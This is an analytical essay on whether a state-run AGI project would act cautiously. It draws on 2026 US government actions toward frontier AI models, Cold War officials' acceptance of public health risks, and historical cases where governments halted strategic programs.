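The codes involve some judgement. The order on Fable 5, for example, could have slowed Anthropic's research if it had lasted, because it kept foreign researchers from using the company's best models. No row lists loss of control as a risk, although auditors under the Accord could presumably look for signs of it.

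### Cautious about access

Judging by this record, the government may worry about who has the technology but hardly at all about companies building it. Both of its delays affected the release of finished models. It did not order any company to stop training, and the executive order does not restrict development.

The government's reactions to two events in the summer of 2026 are better evidence of its priorities. In June, researchers showed that Fable 5 could find a few minor flaws, and the government had the model taken offline within days. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a real attack on an outside company and came from OpenAI's own research, but the government let OpenAI decide whether to pause. If the government had feared loss of control above all, it would have put more effort into the second case.

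There are innocent explanations for the contrast. OpenAI acted on its own, so officials may have seen no need to force it, and they may have applied pressure in private. Export controls also cover only transfers to foreigners, so an official who uses them will restrict access whatever risk he is worried about. No equivalent law lets officials stop a dangerous training run. But a government that wanted such a law could ask Congress for it, and the White House spent the year promising not to license AI.

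The request about GPT-5.6 kept the model from most American customers as well as foreign ones, so officials were also worried about criminals and careless users at home. They still saw the danger as what outsiders would do with the model.

### Politics or a view of risk

These choices may instead follow politics more than any settled view of risk. The review period went from 90 days to 30 in about two weeks, though nothing had happened in that time to make AI safer. Anthropic, already in a legal fight with the administration, received a legal order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. Lutnick addressed his letter of 30 June to another Anthropic executive instead of Amodei, which Spencer Fane takes as a sign that the two sides had negotiated around a personal quarrel. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials could use their discretion under the executive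 order against companies they were in conflict with, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

The White House also cares about AI's public image. Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, then said that the regulator of listed companies would require those companies to use the term too. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the order to AI's unpopularity with voters in the midterm elections.

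But politics does not explain everything, since an administration that disliked AI regulation changed course within two months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the change to alarm among federal officials and describes the administration as divided. Anthropic helped the White House develop the executive order while the Pentagon still had the company on a blacklist.

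The government may also have treated the two companies differently because it punishes any company that refuses its requests. Officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). OpenAI agreed when officials asked. To distinguish this explanation from a grudge against Anthropic, we would need to see a company on good terms with the White House refuse a request, and none has done so publicly.

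The first reading fits more of the evidence. Politics seems to have affected how harshly officials acted and when, but even their political reversals only moved between a short delay in release and no delay. The argument inside the administration never appeared to be about slowing development.

This suggests that a state project might not be careful. Officials delayed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 because they could not be sure who would use them. In a closed government project, officials would choose every user, so apart from the risk of theft, that concern would mostly disappear. They would need another reason to slow training or internal use, and in 2026 they did not publicly act on one.

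## What risks to public health did Cold War governments knowingly accept?

The nuclear weapons programs of the Cold War show what risks officials accepted when a state ran a dangerous technology itself. The first risk they considered came up in the summer of 1942, when Edward Teller, who later helped design the hydrogen bomb, asked a few physicists at Berkeley whether a nuclear explosion might fuse the nitrogen in the air. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

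### The ignition calculation

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about Teller's worry that an atomic bomb could set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen in the air. Hans Bethe, who would soon head theory at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, found mistakes in Teller's assumptions and thought such a reaction extremely unlikely. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists were relying on theory when they exploded the first bomb in July 1945.

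In a secret 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues explained why a nuclear bomb should not ignite the atmosphere. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it mainly as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Where the three lacked data, they assumed the worst case, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. They still asked for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than they had assumed.

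According to Nautilus, a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck is the source of the popular claim that Compton would allow the project to continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Bethe rejected the figure, saying that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probability. Enrico Fermi was joking when he offered bets on whether the first test would destroy the world. Compton did recall thinking that Nazi rule would be better than a chance of ending humanity, but he wrote this years later, when he knew that the bomb had worked safely.

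The scientists took the danger seriously and got the right answer, but Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that no outsider checked their work and that they had reason to want a reassuring result. In a somewhat similar calculation in 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion.

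### What the Atomic Energy Commission knew about fallout

Fallout was evident from the first bomb, which burned the backs of cattle in New Mexico and spoiled photographic film more than a thousand miles away. By March, 1947, Reines was estimating for Los Alamos how many bombs it would take to contaminate the air (*Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, 1947).

The Atomic Energy Commission had been testing bombs in the Pacific, which was slow and expensive. After the Korean War began, it asked for a site at home, and President Truman approved Nevada in December 1950. The Commission tried to test when the wind blew away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so the heaviest fallout landed on small towns and ranches in Nevada and Utah.

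Fallout from the first Nevada tests reached Rochester, New York, within days. Kodak, which made film there, complained, and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to tell film manufacturers about future tests in advance. It made no similar arrangement with dairy farmers, although the most serious exposure for most Americans came through milk. Cows graze over a large area and pass radioactive iodine-131 into their milk. The iodine collects in the thyroid, and a child gets a higher dose than an adult from the same glass because a child's thyroid is smaller.

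According to the 1995 *ACHRE Report* by President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, scientists did not understand the danger from contaminated milk in 1949 but worked it out soon afterwards. The Atomic Energy Commission therefore can't claim ignorance for most of the 1950s. The court in *Allen v. United States* heard that officials chose not to test milk because they feared alarming people.

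The Commission told residents that tests were taking place but played down the danger. In a 1955 booklet it called them active participants in the test program, and in 1957 it advised them not to worry about fallout. After a test in May 1953 produced unusually heavy fallout, officials told people in St. George, Utah, to stay indoors for a few hours. Thousands of sheep died that spring, and the Commission blamed causes such as poor feeding. The ranchers sued and lost in 1956. In 1982 the judge in that case concluded that government officials had deceived his court, but an appeals court overturned that ruling.

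Some commissioners were determined to continue testing regardless of objections. Thomas Murray told his colleagues in February 1955 that they must not let anything interfere with that year's tests. Above-ground testing in Nevada ended in 1962, and the following year a treaty confined American tests to underground sites.

### How many cancers the tests caused

In 1982 Congress ordered a study of the iodine-131 in fallout from nuclear tests, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Questions and Answers on the NCI Fallout Report* (1997). The institute took 15 years to publish it. The study covered 90 tests, each of which exposed people for about two months (*NCI Releases Results of Nationwide Study of Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Tests*, 1997). Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so only about half a percent remains after two months.

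The average American received a total thyroid dose of 1 to 4 rad (an older unit of absorbed radiation), according to *National Cancer Institute summary report about estimated exposures and thyroid doses received* (Hundahl, 1998). Young children typically received several times that, and a child who drank fresh milk from a family cow near the test site could have received far more.

The institute first estimated that the iodine would give between 10,000 and 75,000 people thyroid cancer, nearly all of them exposed before age 15, CancerNetwork reported. It later widened the range to between 11,300 and 212,000, with a central estimate of 49,000. The range is wide because researchers are unsure how much iodine fell in each place, how much contaminated milk each person drank, and how dangerous iodine in the thyroid is compared with X-rays, whose effects they understand better.

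Direct evidence from patients is more limited. A 1993 study compared people who had lived as children in parts of Nevada and Utah with heavy fallout and people who had lived as children in parts of Arizona with little. Those with higher doses had significantly more thyroid tumours, benign and cancerous combined, but there were too few cancers to show a significant link with cancer alone.

About nine in ten people with the kind of thyroid cancer linked to radiation live more than 30 years after diagnosis, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Panel rejects screening for thyroid cancer*. On the central estimate, roughly 5,000 people would die within 30 years of diagnosis, some of them from other causes. The panel rejected mass screening because it found no evidence that screening would improve survival. These estimates leave out every other radioactive substance in the fallout.

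The government's compensation program came late and covered only some of those exposed. The 1990 law paid $50,000 to people with certain diseases who had lived in listed areas downwind, and $75,000 to people who had taken part in tests on site. It expired in June 2024. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) reported that Congress revived it in a tax and spending law signed on 4 July 2025, which raised both payments to $100,000 and added New Mexico. This extended coverage to people who had lived near the first explosion, 80 years after it happened.

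The deadline for new claims is 31 December 2027, according to the claimant guide *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. Stone (2025) objects that temporary programs leave survivors repeatedly unsure whether Congress will renew them. A House bill would raise the maximum compensation to $150,000 and extend the program for 15 years (Exchange Monitor, *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program*, 2026).

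### The Green Run

On 3 December 1949, Hanford, a plutonium plant in Washington State, deliberately released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting plutonium production from the air and the ground, so it could work out how many bombs the Soviet Union could make.

To produce a strong signal, the operators dropped their main precautions. They normally let used reactor fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, by which time almost all the iodine had decayed. This fuel had cooled for only 16 days, so it still contained a quarter of its iodine, about a thousand times as much as it would have had after 96 days. They also did not use the scrubbers, which normally caught around 90 percent of the iodine. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) puts the total release, including other radioactive material, at almost 28,000 curies.

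The weather was much worse than planned, but Jack Healy, a radiation safety specialist at Hanford, decided to go ahead. The plume hung over the area for days, and readings on vegetation reached 400 times the permanent limit meant to protect livestock. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to staff negligible but wrote that the plant's safety divisions would resist a repeat. The 1995 committee thought the effects on public health were quite limited, and considered this lucky because the planners did not know that milk could expose people to the radiation. It struggled to find any benefit from the release. The Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work never mention the Green Run, and the public did not hear of it until 1986.

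### Experiments on patients and a city

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the nuclear program injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, almost all without their informed consent. They wanted to know how fast the body excretes plutonium so they could set safe limits for workers. Other researchers gave radioactive substances to patients, prisoners and children, mostly in small doses that probably did no physical harm.

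Officials knew that the public would object. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to classify as secret any document on human experiments that could hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits, according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). A document published by the Department of Energy shows that an official warned that the plutonium injections could expose the government to a "devastating lawsuit". The Commission meanwhile told the public that it kept secrets only for national security. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) reported that the 1995 committee concluded that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and dishonesty that followed.

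In September 1950 a Navy ship sprayed two kinds of bacteria into the wind off San Francisco to see how a germ attack would spread. The Army calculated that nearly all of the city's 800,000 people had inhaled thousands of particles. Officials believed both kinds were harmless, so although they knowingly exposed the public, they probably did not think they were risking illness. Soon afterwards, eleven patients at a local hospital developed infections with one of the species, *Serratia marcescens*, and one patient, Edward Nevin, died. Nobody has proved that the Navy's bacteria killed him. His family learned of the test from the press in 1976 and sued, but they lost under the same legal exception for discretionary decisions under which the fallout victims had lost.

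### Soldiers and villagers in the Soviet Union

On 14 September 1954, near Totskoye in the southern Urals, a Soviet bomber dropped a nuclear weapon about twice as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Around 45,000 soldiers then practised attacking and defending close to where it had exploded. Officials had clearly thought about the danger, because they had moved people out of the nearest villages and the bomb went off high enough to limit local fallout. But many soldiers had little or no protective equipment, and they had to promise to keep the exercise secret for 25 years, even from their doctors. Reliable medical records are scarce, and nobody knows how many of the soldiers became ill.

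The Techa river is a worse case, because the danger lasted for years in places where families lived. From 1949 the Mayak plutonium plant poured radioactive waste into the river, most of it in 1950 and 1951. About 28,000 people lived downstream, and many of them drank the water, fished in it and grazed cattle on its banks. The plant's leaders knew the waste was dangerous, but proper storage would have delayed plutonium production. After surveyors found severe contamination in 1951, the plant sent most of its waste to a small lake with no outlet. Two years later the authorities began moving villagers away without telling them the real reason. Long-term studies have found more leukaemia and other cancers among people who received higher radiation doses.

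### Rivalry, secrecy or the standards of the time

| Case | Who decided | Who bore the risk | Benefit claimed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Oppenheimer and Compton | Everyone | A bomb before Germany had one | Calculations showing it could not happen |
| Nevada tests | The Commission, with the President's approval | People downwind, soldiers, children across the country | Faster weapons development | Tests moved underground |
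| Green Run | The Air Force, the Commission and General Electric | Families near Hanford | Intelligence on Soviet plutonium | A single release, which safety staff opposed repeating |
| Radiation experiments | Doctors and several agencies | Patients, prisoners, soldiers | Safety limits, medical knowledge | Stricter federal consent rules by 1974 |
| San Francisco | The Navy and the Army | The city's residents | Defence against germ warfare | Open-air germ tests stopped in 1969 |
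| Totskoye | Soviet leaders, with Marshal Zhukov in command | Soldiers, nearby villagers | Practice for nuclear war | A single exercise, with a smaller one elsewhere in 1956 |
| Techa river | Plant leaders under the secret police chief, Beria | Villagers downstream | Plutonium sooner | Waste diverted to a lake |

Rivalry explains much of why governments accepted these risks. Every benefit in the table except medical knowledge depended on having an enemy, and officials at Hanford took more care once the wartime urgency had passed. The plant released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947. A safety panel then told the new Atomic Energy Commission that wartime risks were no longer justified, and by 1949 daily releases had fallen to a thousandth of their peak. In December of that year, three months after the first Soviet bomb, the Green Run briefly raised them again.

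But rivalry can't explain why officials failed to take simple precautions. Parents could have given their children powdered milk for a few weeks after each test, while the iodine decayed. This wouldn't have delayed any bomb, and it would have revealed very little to the Soviet Union, since the Commission announced most of its Nevada tests. The problem was that advice about milk would have frightened people, who might then have tried to stop the tests.

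Officials also concealed the risk from the Hanford plutonium plant. In 1946 security agents took a Hanford biologist to nearby farms, introduced him as an Agriculture Department expert, and had him secretly measure the iodine in cattle. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing, but for many years the plant gave the public neither figures nor a warning. Officials worried about publicity, as before, but here they also had a military reason for secrecy, because an enemy might have worked out Hanford's plutonium output from the contamination. It is hard to say which reason mattered more.

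The standards of the time are a partial excuse. Scientists in 1949 did not know about the risk from contaminated milk, and doctors often experimented on patients in ways that would now end their careers. But the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the Atomic Energy Commission had set out a requirement for informed consent in 1947 and kept it secret. The officials who wrote that rule must have understood the need for consent at the time.

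Private companies hid hazards too. In 1935 the president of an asbestos manufacturer wrote to a rival's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". A chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds concluded from a review in 1953 that research tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 the big tobacco companies, including Reynolds, told newspaper readers that there was no proof smoking caused the disease. Cigarettes have killed far more Americans than fallout from the Nevada nuclear tests.

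The state could, however, conceal risks more easily than private companies could. Lawsuits eventually forced the asbestos and tobacco companies to hand over their files, while the government could classify its own and claim immunity from damages. In at least one case, a private contractor wanted to be more careful than the officials. Du Pont, which ran Hanford during the war, proposed a practice evacuation, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, refused because it would break security.

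### From some citizens to everyone

Most of these decisions put people other than the decision-makers at risk, including residents of southern Utah and people who drank from the Techa River. Scientists at Los Alamos, who lived beside their laboratory, tested bomb parts with explosions that scattered radioactive lanthanum. After studying the contamination in 1949 and 1950, they tested only when the wind blew away from the town and the laboratory. The wind then often blew towards Pueblo and Spanish-speaking communities, which were farther away and received lower doses. The laboratory made no concerted effort to tell the Pueblo people about these tests until 1994.

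The harm in Nevada and on the Techa is good evidence that governments will sacrifice some citizens for a military advantage, but weak evidence that they would knowingly risk their own lives. A leader who accepts thousands of cancers among strangers may still refuse a small chance of dying with everyone else. Fallout from Nevada reached virtually every county in the United States and presumably contaminated the milk that officials' own children drank, but the risk to any one child was small.

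The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere is a closer parallel to the risk from a misaligned AGI, because the people in charge would have died too. They investigated at once, which is encouraging, but they gave up very little by doing so. The calculations soon favoured going ahead, so Compton never had to decide whether to abandon the bomb because of the risk.

Leaders could also put everyone at risk without believing they were doing so. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the safety panel for tests of radiological weapons in Utah, strongly supported the weapons and was greatly disappointed when the program ended. His panel seems to have acted responsibly, and he raised several dangers himself. But AGI researchers have no equation that can show misalignment to be impossible, so a safety chairman who wanted the project to succeed could sincerely judge the risk to be small.

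## When have governments halted their own strategic programs?

The United States gave up Hamilton's radiological weapons and other strategic programs during the Cold War. Governments have also abandoned germ weapons, a nuclear-powered bomber, a supersonic airliner and even finished atomic bombs. Fear of the technology played some part, but more often the people in charge decided they didn't need it.

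### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to make enemy troops temporarily ill, and would keep only defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that some living things produce. The Army destroyed its stocks over the next three years.

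Soon after taking office, Nixon had ordered the first review in more than 15 years. He said existing policy was unclear and the programs lacked direction, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). The Army was also in trouble with Congress because a nerve gas test in Utah in March 1968 had apparently killed thousands of sheep.

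A staff summary for the National Security Council noted that all biological agents decay, so the Army had to keep replacing them. Sixteen tons of wheat rust, a fungus that destroys crops, cost $800,000 a year. The government had already paused replacements until the review ended, which made the stocks easier to give up. The staff thought almost any industrial country could make such weapons but knew of none that considered them important to its security. They admitted that their intelligence was very limited.

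The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep some ability to make biological weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and most civilian advisers thought these weapons added little. Germs take days to make people ill, so they can't stop an attack, and a change of wind may blow them back on the side that released them. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, the country would respond with nuclear weapons.

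Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the American biological weapons program, points out that Nixon ended the program just as 25 years of work had succeeded. Trials in the Pacific during the 1960s suggested that a single aircraft could spread disease over thousands of square kilometres. The weapons probably worked, which may have been another reason to stop. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that America already had nuclear weapons and that its biological program would only show poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it.

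Nixon was much less willing to give up weapons his armed forces wanted. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) treated chemical weapons differently from biological ones. The United States kept its chemical stockpile, promising only not to use lethal or incapacitating agents first, and continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Not everyone complied with the order on biological weapons. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people.

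### The Soviet Union does the opposite

Between 1969 and 1971, as the United States was ending its biological weapons program, Soviet leaders decided to build a far larger one based on genetic engineering. In April 1972 they signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet program eventually included five military facilities and nearly 50 civilian institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Western governments learned its full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

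The records remain closed, so most of what outsiders know about the Soviet decision comes from scientists too junior to take part in it. Zilinskas (2016) pieced together an account from interviews with them in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. In the late 1960s, some Soviet defence officials held much the same view as Nixon. They thought their existing biological weapons program was ineffective and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal.

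Two men helped overcome these doubts. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind after Stalin and Khrushchev suppressed genetics. He reportedly said the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing program, wanted to preserve it and probably expand it. Both could argue that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering in new weapons. Zilinskas adds that Brezhnev may have welcomed a large military program as an answer to colleagues who disliked his improving relations with Washington.

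Nixon's halt did little to weaken this argument, because many Soviet officials didn't believe it had happened. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that his visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program was continuing. Senior intelligence officers probably knew it had stopped, but military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces get money.

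The United States had also damaged its own credibility. In the late 1960s it ran a covert campaign to deceive the Soviet Union into believing that the United States had a secret germ weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a history Zilinskas co-wrote, which calls the campaign "a horrendous mistake" because it may have reinforced existing Soviet suspicions.

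One country's halt can even make a weapon more attractive to its rival. Zilinskas thinks the Soviet military valued the surprise of a new germ, since an adversary that didn't know about it couldn't prepare a vaccine. A treaty without inspections made the Soviet biological weapons program easier to hide. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed, but since Putin took office Russia has maintained that it was purely defensive.

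### Two aircraft that cost too much

The United States began work on a nuclear-powered bomber in 1946. A reactor would heat the air passing through its jet engines, so that the plane could stay up for days without refuelling. The government halted the program in March 1961, after spending about $1,040 million. According to GAO, no aircraft had flown on nuclear power by then, and nobody had built a prototype.

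In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, President Kennedy (1961) said he had ordered a reappraisal of all American defence strategy that January. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* quotes him as saying that the chance of a "militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future is still very remote". The first experimental flight alone would have cost at least another billion dollars. Manufacturers protested loudly, but long-range missiles and missile submarines could already do much of the bomber's intended job.

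Officials had doubted the aircraft for years before they cancelled it. In 1953 an earlier defense secretary, Charles Wilson, cancelled its planned test flights, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *History in Two*, yet the program lasted another eight years. Its purpose kept changing between long-term research and building a weapon urgently. GAO found that the government had spent about $17 million on facilities it hardly used. Fear of the Soviet Union helped keep the program going. In December 1958 *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber was already flying.

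In March 1971 Congress refused to pay any more for a supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing with government money. President Nixon wanted to continue, but the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and the possible damage to the upper atmosphere. By then the government had spent close to a billion dollars, and the prototypes were unfinished. In May the House voted to revive the project, but the Senate refused.

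The vote is striking because the United States was behind. The Soviet Tu-144 had first flown in 1968 and the British-French Concorde in 1969, and supporters warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation. Congress accepted that risk, and the country lost very little, because Concorde sold badly and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. But Congress would probably have been less willing to fall behind on a bomber, which could help decide a war.

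### Pauses in nuclear testing

The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 while their weapons were still improving quickly. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests from 31 October so that talks on a permanent ban could begin. He was responding partly to public fear of fallout, and he overruled objections from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. Britain joined the pause, and the Soviet Union followed after two final tests in early November.

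The announcement of a pause at first sped up testing, because both sides hurried to test before it took effect. The United States exploded 77 devices in 1958, more than twice as many as in any earlier year, and nearly half of them in the last seven weeks before the deadline.

Verification caused trouble from the beginning. Eastern and Western scientists had agreed that about 180 monitoring stations could detect explosions down to 5 kilotons, roughly a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Within months, new American data showed that small underground tests would be harder to identify than the scientists had thought. The pause in testing held for almost three years without a treaty, but laboratories continued weapons research.

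The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would. It exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the most powerful bomb in history. Soviet scientists had clearly been preparing during the pause. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first of these Soviet tests, and both countries kept testing underground after the 1963 treaty.

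The pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1992 lasted much longer. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests the year before, and then the Soviet Union collapsed. Congress forced a nine-month halt on President George H. W. Bush, who still wanted to test. He signed the bill partly because it also contained money for a particle accelerator in Texas. President Clinton extended the halt, and it held for more than thirty years. In October 2025, however, President Trump said that America would start testing on an equal basis with other countries.

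The United States gave up much less by pausing nuclear tests in 1992 than it had in 1958. It had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, had a large working arsenal and could study the weapons' ageing parts with computers and laboratory experiments. The pause restricted new designs, which the armed forces needed less urgently by then, and left every existing bomb in place.

### Sweden and South Africa

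Swedish military researchers began studying the atomic bomb in 1945, and by the mid-1950s the country's supreme commander was publicly asking for one. Sweden had the uranium and the engineers to build it. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, with the party's women's organization firmly against the bomb, so Prime Minister Tage Erlander kept postponing the decision. His government allowed research only into protection against nuclear weapons, but researchers could still do a good deal of design work under that category.

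The delay allowed other arguments against the bomb to gain support. The bomb would have competed for money with new fighter aircraft, and many officers came to prefer the aircraft. Swedish leaders also had reason to expect American help in a war, despite Sweden's official neutrality. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended the remaining work in the early 1970s. It still had more than three kilograms of plutonium in 2012, when it sent the material to the United States.

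South Africa had six complete nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them soon after becoming president in 1989, and told the world only in March 1993, after the work was finished. He said that the threat had passed, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The bombs also stood in the way of better relations with other countries. Critics suspect that white leaders also didn't want a black government to inherit the bombs.

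International inspectors later checked the dismantling and found no sign that South Africa had kept a bomb. Their work was harder because officials had already shredded most of the program's documents. South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium, which would have made it easier to rebuild the weapons.

### The bomb after Germany's defeat

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience once the German danger had gone.

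The project sped up instead. Oppenheimer later testified that he didn't think his laboratory had ever worked harder to save time than after the German surrender. The first test took place on 16 July, and three weeks later the United States bombed Hiroshima. Some scientists in Chicago petitioned the President not to use the bomb before offering Japan surrender terms, but their petition never reached him.

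American leaders had found new uses for the bomb, which might end the war with Japan without an invasion and would strengthen them against the Soviet Union. The project's cost, about $2 billion, was another reason to continue. James Byrnes, a senior White House official, had warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. An expensive program is easier to cancel when it has achieved little, as with the nuclear bomber, than when it is a few months from success.

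### Do states stop only what they don't need?

| Program | Military value | Cost | Substitutes | Rival's position | Verification | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Disputed | Low | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Secretly expanding | None in the treaty | Fairly easy |
| Nuclear aircraft, 1961 | Remote | $1 billion, with more to come | Missiles, submarines | No working aircraft | Not needed | Slow |
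| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Very little | Almost $1 billion | Ordinary jets | Two rivals ahead | Not needed | Slow and expensive |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | High | Low | Existing bombs, laboratory work | Close behind | Poor for small tests | Easy |
| Nuclear tests, 1992 | Falling | Low | Existing bombs, computer models | Collapsed | Much better | Fairly easy |
| Swedish bomb, 1968 | Doubtful by the end | High for a small country | Aircraft, likely US help | Far ahead | Treaty inspections | Possible for years |
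| South African bombs, 1989 | Falling | Modest | Better relations abroad | Threat receding | Inspections afterwards | Easier with the uranium |
| Manhattan Project, 1945 (continued) | Very high | $2 billion, mostly spent | Invasion, ordinary bombing | Germany defeated | None | Never tested |

Most of these cases fit the idea that states stop programs they judge to be of little use. The idea also fits the Manhattan Project, which lost its original purpose but continued because it was still useful. A program's usefulness depended on how much it added to what the state already had. Germ weapons might have been valuable to a country without nuclear weapons, and a state gives up less by banning tests after its thousandth than after its hundredth.

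The 1958 pause in nuclear testing is the clearest exception. Military leaders valued the tests and their main rival was close behind, but the President stopped them. It was also the first pause to break down. Sweden is a partial exception. Its politicians held back the bomb for years while senior officers wanted it, but many of those officers had lost interest by the time Sweden gave it up permanently.

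Other programs continued despite doubts about their usefulness. The nuclear aircraft program survived for years after a defense secretary had lost faith in it, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program although some officials saw little use in the weapons. Being useless is therefore not enough to end a program. Somebody powerful also has to want to end it, and companies, generals or ambitious scientists may want to keep it.

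Leaders also have good reason to belittle whatever they are giving up, which makes this test of the idea less reliable. Nixon, for example, was unlikely to announce that he was abandoning an excellent weapon. Doubts expressed before a decision are better evidence than reasons given afterwards, and Nixon's advisers disagreed before the United States gave up its germ weapons.

### The programs that people remember

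AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for technologies that people held back from despite strong incentives to pursue them. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if the decision-makers held back because of concern about harm to others rather than to themselves. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons only as plausible cases that the group has not yet examined.

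AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. With nuclear power and vaccine trials, public disapproval worked mainly through regulators, who are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well.

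These cases seem to show that people sometimes give up useful things, but the group's biggest doubt is whether anyone who could have gone ahead would have gained much. Cheaper, cleaner power benefits a whole population, while a power company receives only part of that benefit. A government with its own AGI, however, would keep the military advantage for itself. The officials who approved the system would also share the credit, so they would have less reason than a regulator to be cautious.

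A list of halted programs is weak evidence of how often governments halt them. Suppose governments run 100 programs, half of them useful, and stop 18 of the useless ones and 2 of the useful ones. They have left 32 of the 50 useless programs running, but a list of the halted programs would make them look good at stopping useless ones, because 90% of the programs on it were useless.

Governments may have shown restraint more often than this list suggests. Nixon announced his decision publicly, but historians can easily miss an idea that officials rejected after one meeting or a secret program that they quietly closed. Governments may also have continued programs that everyone believes they stopped. The Soviet program, for example, stayed secret for almost two decades.

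### Which conditions an AGI project would meet

Like the programs that governments gave up, a state AGI project would be very expensive, and officials could stop it without destroying what they had. They could stop training but keep the chips and existing models. This would make a pause easier to accept, but a rival would have less reason to believe that it would last.

Stopping development while continuing to use existing models would be more like the nuclear test pause of 1992 than the end of the germ weapons program. The armed forces would keep what they had, and might accept the halt if the next system seemed to offer little more. But as with the test pause of 1958, a government that knew a halt was coming could rush its largest training runs beforehand, then work out improvements during the halt to use as soon as it ended.

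The project would not meet the condition that mattered most, because officials would be building AGI for a great military advantage they expected it to give them and that nothing else they owned would provide. Nuclear weapons might deter an attack by a country with AGI, but they can't do research or break into a network. If China were close behind, the rivalry would look more like 1958 than 1992.

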